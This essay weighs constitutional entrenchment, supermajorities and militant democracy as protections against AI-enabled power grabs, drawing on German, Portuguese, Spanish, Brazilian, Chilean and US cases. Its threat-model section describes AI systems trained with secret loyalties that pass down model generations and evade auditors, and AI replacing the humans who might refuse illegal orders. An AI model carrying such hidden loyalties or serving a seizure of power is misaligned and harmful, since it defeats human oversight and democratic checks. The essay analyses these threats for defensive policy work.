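# Constitutional entrenchment, supermajority rules and militant democracy as protection against AI power grabs

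## What entrenchment, militant democracy and AI-enabled power grabs are

Entrenchment makes a legal rule harder to change or repeal than an ordinary statute. Most written constitutions entrench their own text, typically by requiring a supermajority (a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds) for any amendment. The related idea of militant democracy covers legal powers to restrict parties or people who work to abolish democracy, and party bans are the best-known example. Lawyers developed both ideas with extremist parties, generals and overreaching presidents in mind.

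An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure or extension of power by a person or small group in which AI replaces the human cooperation once needed. Researchers have proposed safeguards, such as a cap on the number of autonomous weapons one person may command. But the person a safeguard restrains may hold the office that can repeal it. Entrenchment and militant democracy are two ways to guard against this, though both sacrifice some flexibility and legitimacy.

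### The threat

Seizing a state has always taken many people to drive the tanks, staff the ministries and keep the power stations running, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar based their account of the new threat on this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025). They pointed out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society whatever its constitution provides. People can refuse quietly, as when an official takes three weeks over a one-day task. They can also refuse openly, as several commanders did when given orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, an example cited in Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Once AI systems do the work of those commanders and officials, nobody is left to refuse, unless developers have built the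 systems to do so.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three ways in which advanced AI raises the risk of a power grab. The most visible is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one leader. This can arise without a plot, because a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to ask that military systems obey his orders. If developers, rushed by a crisis abroad, train the systems to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, the systems will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

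A chief executive could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him. If he had already replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI, he could tell those systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to its successors, including the ones used in weapons. By the time a military tester examined the product, the tampering might be several generations old. The Forethought researchers conceded that the deception anyone could train into a model in early 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods would improve. But they worried that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

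The last factor is exclusive access. If only a handful of people can use the strongest systems for weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy, they gain an advantage over everyone who might check them, even if no army has automated anything. The three researchers noted that a small group could also use these systems to find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards, a use that bears directly on entrenchment.

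They thought three kinds of people were most likely to act: heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A president or prime minister would be attempting a self-coup, in which someone who already holds office lawfully seizes power, and could present each step as an exercise of existing authority. A commander would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A company leader has no public office to abuse, so would have to rely on hidden loyalties, hacking the state's weapons or secretly building new ones. Cheap AI surveillance and propaganda could also speed up democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and other checks.

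The argument reasons from how AI could enable a power grab. Its scenarios are illustrative and assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields. The first two factors also assume that governments and armies deploy such systems widely. The argument is supported by the long record of coups that failed, or never started, because soldiers would not take part.

The remedies in the Forethought report include buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures while gaining power, but it expects a few to be harder to remove, such as terms of service that a company enforces by technical means. Fourteen months later, a US president moved against that kind of check. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*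 (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or prevent its use. The stated purpose of protecting troops in the field is a serious one, but the requirement also removes a company's ability to refuse.

### The levels of legal protection

How exposed a safeguard is depends first on who can lawfully remove it.

| Level | Who can change or remove the rule | Example |
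|---|---|---|
| Executive directive | The executive alone, sometimes a single official | US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| Statute | A simple majority of the legislature, in the US normally with the president's signature | The yearly US defense authorization acts |
| Statute with a special majority | A larger share of the legislature than ordinary laws need | Spain's organic laws, which need an absolute majority of all members of the lower house |
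| Constitutional provision | A supermajority, in some countries joined by states or voters | Most articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949: two thirds in both chambers |
| Eternity clause | Nobody, short of replacing the constitution | Article 79(3) of the Basic Law |
| Treaty | The state itself, by withdrawing on the treaty's terms | The European Convention on Human Rights, with six months' notice |

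An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that forbids certain amendments. The treaty comes last in the table because it works from outside the country's own legal system, and it is not necessarily the strongest protection. A government that withdraws from a treaty has to answer to other states, but in some countries the executive can withdraw without asking the legislature.

The directive on autonomous weapons shows how easily rules at the lowest level can be changed. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that select and attack targets on their own once activated. Developers must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development,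 and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The department made these rules for itself, and no legislature voted on them or on any of the later changes described here. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A successor, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version in January 2023 that cancelled the first. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a further update within 90 days, in the same memorandum that dealt with companies' power to switch systems off. One sentence of that memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance.

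Forethought's paper on policy ideas describes autonomous weapons as "only governed by a DOD Directive, which could be rescinded at any point". This is about right for the rules on how autonomous a weapon may be, but slightly overstated as a description of all the law that applies. The law of war covers every weapon, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law.

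Legislators have responded with questions and a draft law. A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the defense secretary six written questions about the coming revision and requested answers within two weeks. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act on June 10, and according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into statute. If the draft became law, a president could no longer cancel the requirement alone, though a later Congress could repeal it as easily as any other law.

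A statute also offers no protection where the executive can act under powers it already has. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to put the military's scattered drone programs under a single four-star headquarters, and Congress must authorize such a command by statute. But the officials in charge wrote in a November 30, 2026 memo that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

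Entrenching the directive would not fix a gap in its content. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. A commander who sent autonomous weapons to surround a parliament would do so intentionally. An AI-enabled power grab requires only one person, whose judgment might be enough to satisfy the rule. Gallego's questions likewise concern friendly fire, civilian casualties and access to foreign bases. If Congress or a constitutional convention entrenched the present wording, it would preserve a useful protection against accidents but very little against coups. Forethought's policy paper has ideas that address coups more directly: limiting the autonomous force that any one person can command, and requiring several people to authorize its use.

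### Militant democracy and the lesson of Weimar

The term militant democracy comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. In 1937 he published two articles in the *American Political Science Review* under the title *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*. Loewenstein treated fascism as a technique for winning power more than as a body of ideas. Fascist movements used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to attack the system that guaranteed them, and democracies allowed this out of a legalism he considered suicidal. He reviewed the laws European states had passed in response, such as bans on private armies and party uniforms, and argued that democracies should use such measures even if they restricted fundamental rights to some degree.

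His main example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. Hitler's party never won a majority in a free national election, though people often say it did. Its best result was 37.3 percent, in July 1932, and it fell to 33.1 percent that November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 at the head of a coalition. The Nazis won only 43.9 percent even in the election that March, which was held after an emergency decree had suspended basic rights and while the police and stormtroopers were hunting the party's opponents.

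The Nazis then needed a supermajority to pass the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Weimar constitution required two thirds of the votes for such an act, with two thirds of the members present. The act passed by 444 to 94. The government had kept all 81 Communist deputies away, by arrest or by driving them into hiding, but the act would have passed even if they had voted against it, because 444 is more than two thirds of the full house of 647. The Nazis and their nationalist partners held only 340 seats. The remaining votes came from the Catholic Centre Party and some smaller parties, whose deputies could have used the two-thirds rule to block the act but gave way, voting with stormtroopers in the building.

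Germany's Basic Law contains several safeguards based on lessons from the Weimar Republic. In Weimar, a two-thirds majority could pass laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text, so the Basic Law requires every amendment to change the wording openly. Article 79(3) puts certain principles beyond the reach of any majority, and the Federal Constitutional Court can ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order.

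Weimar may have had more legal means to defend itself than Loewenstein's account suggests. Parliament passed a Law for the Protection of the Republic in 1922. The authorities banned the Nazi party after its failed putsch of 1923, and the national government banned the stormtroopers in April 1932, but the next government lifted that ban two months later. On this reading, the republic had legal tools but its leaders stopped using them. Militant democracy is also difficult to apply to AI power grabs because Loewenstein was thinking of movements that start outside government and work their way in. A head of government planning a self-coup would already control, or at least influence, many of the bodies that apply militant measures.

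### A call for a constitutional amendment

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he would support civil-liberties legislation "(or maybe even a constitutional amendment)" with stronger guardrails against AI-powered abuses. He doesn't elaborate on the amendment. The passage is about domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, two uses of AI that he regards as entirely illegitimate. In his example, the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches. This mattered little when nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

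Amodei treats autonomous weapons separately because democracies also have legitimate uses for them. He fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes great caution and perhaps oversight by branches other than the executive. His suggestion of an amendment therefore does not obviously extend to autonomous weapons, the case closest to a coup. It is also in tension with his advice elsewhere in the essay to keep regulation limited and simple until there is stronger evidence of danger, because an amendment is about the hardest kind of rule to correct later. Forethought's policy paper is warier of amendments. It argues that constitutional changes are hard, and that the more of these problems governments can solve without them, the better.

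## Deciding whether a safeguard should be hard to repeal

Amodei and Forethought each mention constitutional change only in a parenthesis, but political theorists have argued for more than two centuries over whether one generation of lawmakers should bind the next. Most of their arguments apply to AI safeguards with some adjustment.

### The case for a lock

Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard model of precommitment, in which someone who expects to be weak later removes the tempting option in advance. In politics the weak moment is usually an emergency. A government under attack might well ask for one person to command all of its autonomous weapons, and legislators would find it hardest to refuse during the attack.

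Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, defended constitutional limits on other grounds in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that such limits can give a people power as well as take it away. Rules for holding elections or passing laws make self-government possible, as the rules of chess and grammar make it possible to play and speak. A generation that settles these rules also saves later generations from having to settle them again. A rule that no one person may command most of a country's armed force arguably also makes self-government possible, since later voters can decide very little if someone with a drone army makes the decisions.

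Elster later took back part of his analogy in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepted that constitution-makers mostly bind other people rather than themselves. This weakens the case for many constitutional rules, because binding others needs more justification than binding oneself. The objection is weaker here, because these safeguards are meant to bind someone else. A cap on the autonomous weapons one person may command mainly restrains presidents. Unlike most people bound by a law, a president whose party controls the legislature could have the cap repealed shortly before he wanted to exceed it, if it were an ordinary statute.

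*Democracy and Distrust* (1980), by the American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely, offers a way to tell which rules deserve special protection. Ely thought unelected judges should overrule elected politicians mainly when people in office are blocking the channels through which voters could replace them, or when a majority keeps putting the same minority at a disadvantage. Voters can punish an ordinary bad policy at the next election, but that remedy fails when elections no longer work. Ely was discussing how to read an existing constitution, so applying his idea to what should go into one is an extension. It is a natural one, though, and he noted that attempts to freeze particular policies into the US Constitution, such as Prohibition, had mostly gone badly.

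By Ely's standard, a ban on using AI to spy on opposition parties is a good candidate for entrenchment. So is a requirement that several people authorize the domestic use of autonomous force. A licensing rule for medical AI is a poor candidate, however useful, because voters who dislike it can still vote out the government that keeps it.

The timing of a safeguard also matters. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay about how AI companies govern themselves, Andy Hall warned that a constraint has to be in place before the capability arrives. A developer with far better AI than its rivals might outthink its regulators and shape public opinion, and by then nobody could impose a constraint. The same reasoning applies to a government that has already automated its army.

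But Hall, a political economist, also gave a reason to doubt that a written rule is enough. He drew on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England after 1688, in which the Crown respected Parliament's control of taxes because Parliament funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove the monarch. Automated forces would make a threat of removal much less credible. If Hall is right that constraints depend on such incentives, AI might weaken entrenched safeguards while making them more necessary.

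### Objections and replies

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson objected to laws that bind later generations, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to rule it. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that constant expiry would unsettle property and reduce public respect for the government, and that later generations inherit the benefits of earlier decisions along with the burdens. Jefferson had already rejected the argument that expiry is unnecessary because the living can always repeal laws they dislike. He thought factions and private interests obstruct repeal even under ordinary rules, and entrenchment adds a further obstacle.

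A stronger reply than Madison's, for a safeguard against a power grab, is that a successful seizure of power would bind the living far more tightly than any amendment procedure. Jefferson's remedy, a sunset clause, also works badly here. Under such a clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a hostile majority could get rid of the safeguard by doing nothing. Still, the reply justifies entrenching only the core of a safeguard, not the details that drafters like to attach.

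The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment because it departs from majority rule. His *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith about rights and about what democracy requires. A majority vote gives each person's view the same weight. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote to keep the law cancels two votes to change it, and a past majority's view still counts when that majority no longer exists.

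Waldron also thought the story of Ulysses was misleading as a model for entrenchment. Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only that his will would fail, whereas a people that changes its mind on a disputed question may simply have thought again. He compared a people that entrenches a rule to a woman who wavers for years over religion, settles on a faith, and then locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. A later majority that wants to relax a limit on autonomous weapons might have a good reason, such as a neighbouring country's larger drone fleet.

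The best answer to Waldron is that his argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) assumes a society whose democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, while a safeguard against a power grab is meant for when they no longer are. Waldron could reply that people also disagree about which rules keep institutions in order, and that calling a rule a safeguard for democracy doesn't settle the disagreement. This seems right, so the answer works only for rules that hardly anyone could oppose in good faith, and there are probably few of these.

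Lawmakers might also entrench a mistake. Suppose a constitution limited each commander to fifty armed drones. The country might then lose a war against an enemy with thousands of them. Forethought takes this danger seriously: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." The limit also would not apply to a general-purpose AI model that ran a large cyber attack or gave orders to a whole battalion. Forethought expects both uses to become possible, and no specific US rule covers either today.

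Drafters usually propose entrenching the principle and leaving the numbers to an ordinary statute. This helps, but a hostile majority could then keep the principle and make it ineffective by setting the numbers very high.

Incumbents can also entrench their own advantage, as Hungary's governing party did with its two-thirds majority after 2010. They could do the same with rules about AI. A government with enough votes could put a rule like the US order on company off-switches for military AI into a constitution, present it as a safety measure and so make it more or less permanent. A supermajority requirement is meant to force the government to win over part of the opposition, but it fails when one party holds that many seats. Delaying the rule until after the next election helps more, because its drafters can't be sure whom it will restrain. Another useful check is whether a proposal restrains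 the people now in office at least as much as their rivals.

Forethought prefers, for practical reasons, to solve as much as possible without constitutional change. It adds this preference as a caveat to a proposal it marks as speculative, which is to draft new constitutions in case disruption from AI opens a "constitutional moment". The article also lists quicker routes. Congress has to pass defense and intelligence acts every year, and adding provisions to them is easier than passing a separate bill. Companies are now writing the documents that govern their models' behaviour. Such rules can take effect within about a year, and lawmakers or companies can correct them a year later. But a hostile majority can remove them just as fast, so Forethought's view is a good argument for starting with statutes and a weaker one for leaving the rules most at risk of repeal there.

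### A rough test

One inequality captures much of this trade-off. Entrench a safeguard if

r × h × H > w × D

Here r is the chance that a hostile majority attempts repeal, h is the chance that the lock then holds, and H is the harm that the safeguard prevents. The case against the lock depends on w, the chance that the rule proves wrong, and D, the harm from correcting it slowly. H and D can be measured in any shared unit.

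Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values below are only illustrations. With r = 0.05, h = 0.4, H = 100, w = 0.5 and D = 3, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 1.5, which favours entrenchment. If the lock's chance of holding, h, is only 20 percent, the left side falls to 1.0 and the answer reverses. The break-even point is 30 percent. Two people who agree about the danger and the risk of error could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well a constitution restrains a determined government. The record is mixed enough to support either 20 or 40 percent.

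| Change from the starting values | r × h × H | w × D | Entrench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Lock less likely to hold (h = 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Slow correction more costly (D = 5) | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
| Lock less likely to hold, but rule also less likely to be wrong (h = 0.2, w = 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes |

The last row is the most useful for a drafter, who can do little about r or H but can do a lot about w. A rule that requires several people to authorize force is less likely to go out of date than one that names a type of weapon or a number of drones. Even a weak lock is worth having if w is low enough.

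The test assumes that an ordinary statute would never survive a hostile majority, but a second chamber or a reluctant coalition partner might save it. If an ordinary statute had a 15 percent chance of surviving, entrenchment would add only 25 percentage points, and the left side would drop from 2.0 to 1.25, below the cost. The test also treats r as fixed, although entrenchment may discourage some attempts at repeal and lead other governments to capture the constitutional court instead, which could do more damage than the repeal.

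The analysis also leaves out how the risk of error changes over time. A rule about AI might have a small chance of being wrong in its first two years and a large chance after ten.

If someone believes that a power grab could lead to permanent dictatorship, they may set H at 10,000, and almost any safeguard will then pass the test for entrenchment. The formula also works only if the safeguard would prevent the harm while in force, which has to be checked separately. The US directive on autonomous weapons would fail that check because it aims to prevent accidents rather than power grabs. The formula can't account for Waldron's objection that entrenchment treats later voters unfairly even when the rule is right.

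Finally, D depends on who can block a correction. A supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision, and that group may not support democracy. This happened in Germany with a rule about public debt.

### What slow correction cost Germany

Germany entrenched a debt brake in its Basic Law in 2009. The amendment limited the federal government's structural deficit, which is its borrowing adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35 percent of annual GDP. It barred the states from running any structural deficit and made an exception for emergencies. This was the kind of precommitment Elster had described, because politicians expected their successors to spend too much and leave others to pay for it.

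The debt brake held for years, and the Federal Constitutional Court enforced it. In November 2023 the court struck down a budget act that had moved unused borrowing rights into a climate fund. FRFG (2025), a German foundation for the rights of future generations, reported that the fund lost €60 billion as a result. Members of parliament from the CDU/CSU, the centre-right alliance then in opposition, had brought the case. Sixteen months later the alliance led the effort to loosen the brake.

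Germans still disagree about whether the debt brake was a mistake. *Generationengerechte Staatsverschuldung und Investitionen* (2026), from the same foundation (SRzG in German), defends the brake and credits it with bringing public debt back to an acceptable level. Years of low interest rates also helped. Florian Meinel, a constitutional lawyer at Göttingen, told Verfassungsblog in *A Constitutional Ghost From the Past* (2025) that the brake's effects included crumbling infrastructure. In his view, it was an attempt to write into the constitution "an economic policy framework that no longer exists". Even people who think the rule was right in 2009 could accept that Europe's defence situation had changed by 2025.

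By then the parties that wanted to change it, the CDU/CSU, the centre-left SPD and the Greens, were about to lose their two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, the lower house. In the election of 23 February 2025, the far-right AfD and the Left had together won more than enough seats to block an amendment.

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed to amend the Basic Law | 489 | 420 |
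| CDU/CSU and SPD | 403 | 328 |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens | 520 | 413 |
| Smallest blocking minority | 245 | 211 |
| AfD and Left | | 216 |

The Left also wanted to loosen the debt brake, but it opposed borrowing for arms, so nobody could count on its votes. Four days after the election, the law firm Noerr's briefing *New majority in the German Bundestag* (2025) reported that politicians were considering having the old Bundestag pass the amendment instead, before the new one met.

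The CDU/CSU and SPD announced their plan on March 4 and needed the Greens to reach two thirds. The Greens had just lost seats, but in return for their votes they won €100 billion for the climate fund and a wider definition of defence that included intelligence services and aid to countries under attack, according to Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* (2025). The three groups agreed on a text on March 14, and the budget committee approved it two days later, on a Sunday.

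On March 18 the old Bundestag passed the amendment by a final count of 512 to 206, according to the official record, Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 214. Sitzung* (2025). The president had first announced 513 to 207. The amendment needed 489 votes, so it passed with 23 to spare. The upper house, the Bundesrat, approved it on March 21, and the new Bundestag met on March 25.

The amendment kept the debt brake but added large exceptions to it. According to *Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Dullien 2026), governments may now borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 percent of economic output. They also have a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection over 12 years, and the states may together run a structural deficit of 0.35 percent of economic output.

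Opponents went to the Constitutional Court before the vote. Members of the Left argued that the new Bundestag should meet as soon as possible and that recalling the old one stood in the way. The AfD argued that once voters have chosen a new parliament, the old one lacks the legitimacy to take decisions that need a two-thirds majority. The court rejected both arguments. In an order of March 13, it held that the old Bundestag's term ends only when the new one assembles, and that the new one alone decides when to do so, within 30 days of the election (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). The Bundestag's president must recall the old Bundestag if a third of its members ask, and the two groups that had asked held well over half of the seats. In a parallel ruling, the court held that the old Bundestag kept its full powers until its term ended, so that the country would never be without a working parliament.

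In ten decisions, the court refused to stop the vote. Several members of parliament had complained that they had too little time to study the text, and members of the liberal FDP had argued that debt on this scale would unfairly tie down later generations. The court left that second argument to the main proceedings, as Noerr reported, and decided the urgent applications by weighing the consequences of a delay.

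Lawyers still disagree about whether the procedure was legitimate. Meinel saw no strong legal argument against it, because voters elect a Bundestag for a term that includes the weeks before its successor meets. He thought the opponents should have gathered a majority to convene the new Bundestag early. They had little chance of doing so, because the CDU/CSU and SPD held 328 of its 630 seats and preferred the later date. Beck and Sparr (2025), in *Der Alt-Bundestag spielt auf Zeit*, concluded that the court had not adequately recognized the constitutional problem.

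The political complaint was simpler. Johannes Vogel of the FDP told the Bundestag that the CDU/CSU was using the outgoing Bundestag's majorities to do the opposite of what it had promised before the election. Johannes Fechner of the SPD replied that the amendment decided no spending in advance and only gave the next Bundestag an option. He also said that the next Bundestag would not be able to act for months, but it met a week later, and finding the votes was a bigger problem for it than finding the time. Fechner's first point is stronger but incomplete, because the new permissions are also part of the Basic Law and repealing them also takes a two-thirds majority.

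In this case, the test's D included the delay, a rushed text, concessions to the party with the deciding votes and lasting resentment about the procedure. The correction was possible only because a friendlier parliament still had a few weeks left in office. There might be no such opportunity to correct an AI safeguard that proved wrong.

A governing majority that lost its two thirds in an election but kept more than half of the seats could also use this procedure to delete a safeguard. It would recall the old Bundestag for the vote, and would also need the votes in the Bundesrat. If it had lost its simple majority as well, the winners could prevent this by convening the new Bundestag at once, which would end the old one's powers.

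Germany has since struggled to amend the debt brake again. Bundesbank's *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (2025) warned that the debt brake, which now allows unlimited borrowing for defence, no longer guarantees sound public finances in the longer term, and proposed another reform. The government had appointed a commission to prepare one. In April 2026 Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that no reform would come before the next election because the commission's members could not agree. By July they were preparing to give the finance minister three separate proposals, according to ntv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). Even if the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens agreed on one of them, the seats they won in 2025 would leave them seven votes short of a two-thirds majority.

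## Writing the clause: what constitutions already say about computing, data and the brain

Germany's drafters wrote a borrowing figure into the Basic Law, and their successors have struggled to change it. An AI safeguard runs the same risk, and AI changes much faster than public finance. But drafters have precedents, because constitutions have mentioned computers since 1976 and courts have had time to find out which phrases still work.

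### Portugal, Spain and Brazil

A constituent assembly adopted Portugal's constitution in 1976, two years after soldiers overthrew the country's dictatorship. Article 35 gave citizens the right to see the information held about them in "mechanographic records" (punched-card files) and to demand corrections. It barred the use of computers to process data on political convictions, religion or private life, except as anonymous statistics. It also banned assigning each citizen a single national number, which the dictatorship had provided for in a 1973 law.

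Later revisions of Portugal's constitution removed the reference to punched cards. The ban on giving each citizen a single number is still in force but has probably achieved less than its drafters hoped. Since 2007 the country's citizen card has carried separate numbers for civil identity, tax, health and social security. A computer can match records using four numbers almost as easily as one, so people's protection now comes from the ordinary law that restricts such matching.

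Other parts of the article have been more effective. A 1982 revision required parliament to define personal data by statute, but parliament did not do so. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1989 that this failure breached the constitution, and parliament passed a law in 1991. A 1997 revision added a duty to protect personal data through an independent authority. In April 2022 the court relied on Article 35 to strike down a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's traffic and location for a year. Parliament tried again in 2023, and the court rejected that attempt too. Under a 2024 law, companies may keep such data only if judges of the Supreme Court authorize it, so mass retention in Portugal now needs the agreement of two branches.

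Spain's constitution, which about 88 percent of voters approved in a 1978 referendum, deals with computers in one sentence. Article 18(4) requires the legislature to limit their use to protect citizens' honour, their privacy and the full exercise of their rights. The sentence refers to computing in general, names no type of record or machine, and creates no authority. It has needed no revision, mainly because the Constitutional Court was willing to build on it.

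The court's first ruling, in 1993, concerned a man who had asked the government which computer files it kept on him and had received no proper answer. Spain had no data-protection statute when he asked, but the court held that he could rely on the constitution directly. In 2000 it recognized data protection as a separate fundamental right and struck down rules that let public bodies share data too freely. In 2019 it unanimously annulled a provision that let political parties gather people's political opinions from the web, because the legislature had not laid down adequate safeguards. The constitution's phrase about the full exercise of rights was wide enough to cover parties profiling voters with software, which few people can have foreseen in 1978.

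It also mattered who could go to court. Spain's ombudsman brought the cases of 2000 and 2019, and Portugal's ombudsman brought the one on telephone records. People under secret or general surveillance often don't know enough to sue, or each have too little at stake. A clause against mass surveillance should therefore let a public office, such as an ombudsman, sue as well as individuals.

Brazil added data protection to its constitution after a statute and a court ruling had already provided most of the protection. Congress passed a general data-protection law in 2018. In May 2020 the Supreme Court suspended a presidential measure that would have made telephone companies give their customers' names, numbers and addresses to the national statistics agency. The court treated data protection as a right already implicit in the constitution. Congress made the right explicit in February 2022 through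 Constitutional Amendment 115, which needed three fifths of each chamber in two rounds of voting. The amendment covers personal data "including in digital media" and makes the federal government responsible for organizing and supervising data protection. That September the court limited how federal agencies could share data under a presidential decree and ordered the government to make the committee overseeing the sharing more independent.

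The same order would suit AI, as long as no hostile majority repealed the statute before lawmakers had entrenched its principle.

### Chile and the brain

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity before neurotechnology was in wide use. Senator Guido Girardi and four colleagues, drawing on proposals by the Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, had wanted five new rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. Congress dropped all five. Legislators found it too hard to define words such as "mind" and "thoughts", according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026).

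The text that passed requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate their use on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The final votes in the Senate were 39 to 0, and the lower house approved the proposal in principle by 143 to 0 with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues regard this near-unanimity as a warning sign, because legislators had debated very little what effect the wording would have.

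Girardi soon tested them himself. He bought an Insight, a consumer headset from the US company Emotiv that measures the brain's electrical activity. He took the free licence, under which Emotiv stored his brain data in its cloud and he could not export it. He then brought an action for constitutional protection. Emotiv replied that he had consented. It also argued that the data it kept for research were anonymous and had therefore become statistics, which privacy law does not cover.

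In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences says the ruling was unanimous. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino explained in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that the judges held that research needs specific consent, which a company can't infer from a customer's acceptance of its general terms. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device complied with Chilean law.

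This was a real remedy, but the court based it on the old right to privacy as well as on mental integrity. Belisario and colleagues argue that the amendment was redundant because ordinary data-protection law could have produced the same result. They say a machine that reads thoughts doesn't create a new right, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life. They would have preferred to apply existing rights to new technology and leave the details to technical guidelines, which officials can revise.

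Another weakness is that the constitution protects information derived from the brain but makes no institution responsible for that protection. In 2024 the health authority concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, so the authority's ordinary powers did not apply. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that nobody clearly supervises the scores and profiles that software derives from such a headset.

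Congress was supposed to settle this by statute. The bill passed the Senate, and a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it in April 2026, four and a half years after the amendment. Spain took 14 years to pass its first data-protection law after adopting Article 18(4), and Portugal took 15. Such delays do harm even when everyone means well. If a safeguard against a power grab needs a further law to take effect, a hostile majority can defeat it by never passing that law.

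The argument that a new clause would be redundant is strong against most new individual rights, because a competent court can usually derive them from privacy or dignity, for example by extending the privacy of letters to brain scans. It is much weaker against a rule about who must authorize force, because a judge can't easily derive from privacy a requirement that parliament approve a drone operation.

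### Four American states, and a right to compute

Since 2014, voters in four US states have approved amendments on electronic data or personal information. In each case, the state legislature put the proposal on the ballot.

| State | Year | What the amendment added | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 2014 | "Electronic communications and data" to the protection against unreasonable searches | About 75% |
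| New Hampshire | 2018 | A right to live free from government intrusion in "private or personal information" | About 81% |
| Michigan | 2020 | A warrant requirement for electronic data and communications | About 89% |
| Montana | 2022 | "Electronic data and communications" to the protection against unreasonable searches | About 82% |

Missouri voted six weeks after the US Supreme Court held, in *Riley v. California*, that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The amendments in Missouri, Michigan and Montana therefore largely confirmed protection that federal law already gave, though they would matter more if federal courts narrowed that protection. None of the four state amendments seems to have led to a ruling as far-reaching as those in Portugal and Spain.

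Dario Amodei gives the example of a government that records every public conversation. Three of the amendments might not prevent this, because they protect against unreasonable searches, and listening to people in a public square may not count as a search. New Hampshire's wording is more promising, because a court there could decide that a person's political loyalties are private information even if AI worked them out from things said in public.

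The vote shares show that a constitutional rule about data can be very popular. But apart from making some police searches harder, these amendments took no power away from a governor or a legislative majority. A proposal to divide command over armed machines would have more determined opponents, so its drafters shouldn't expect 80 percent of the vote.

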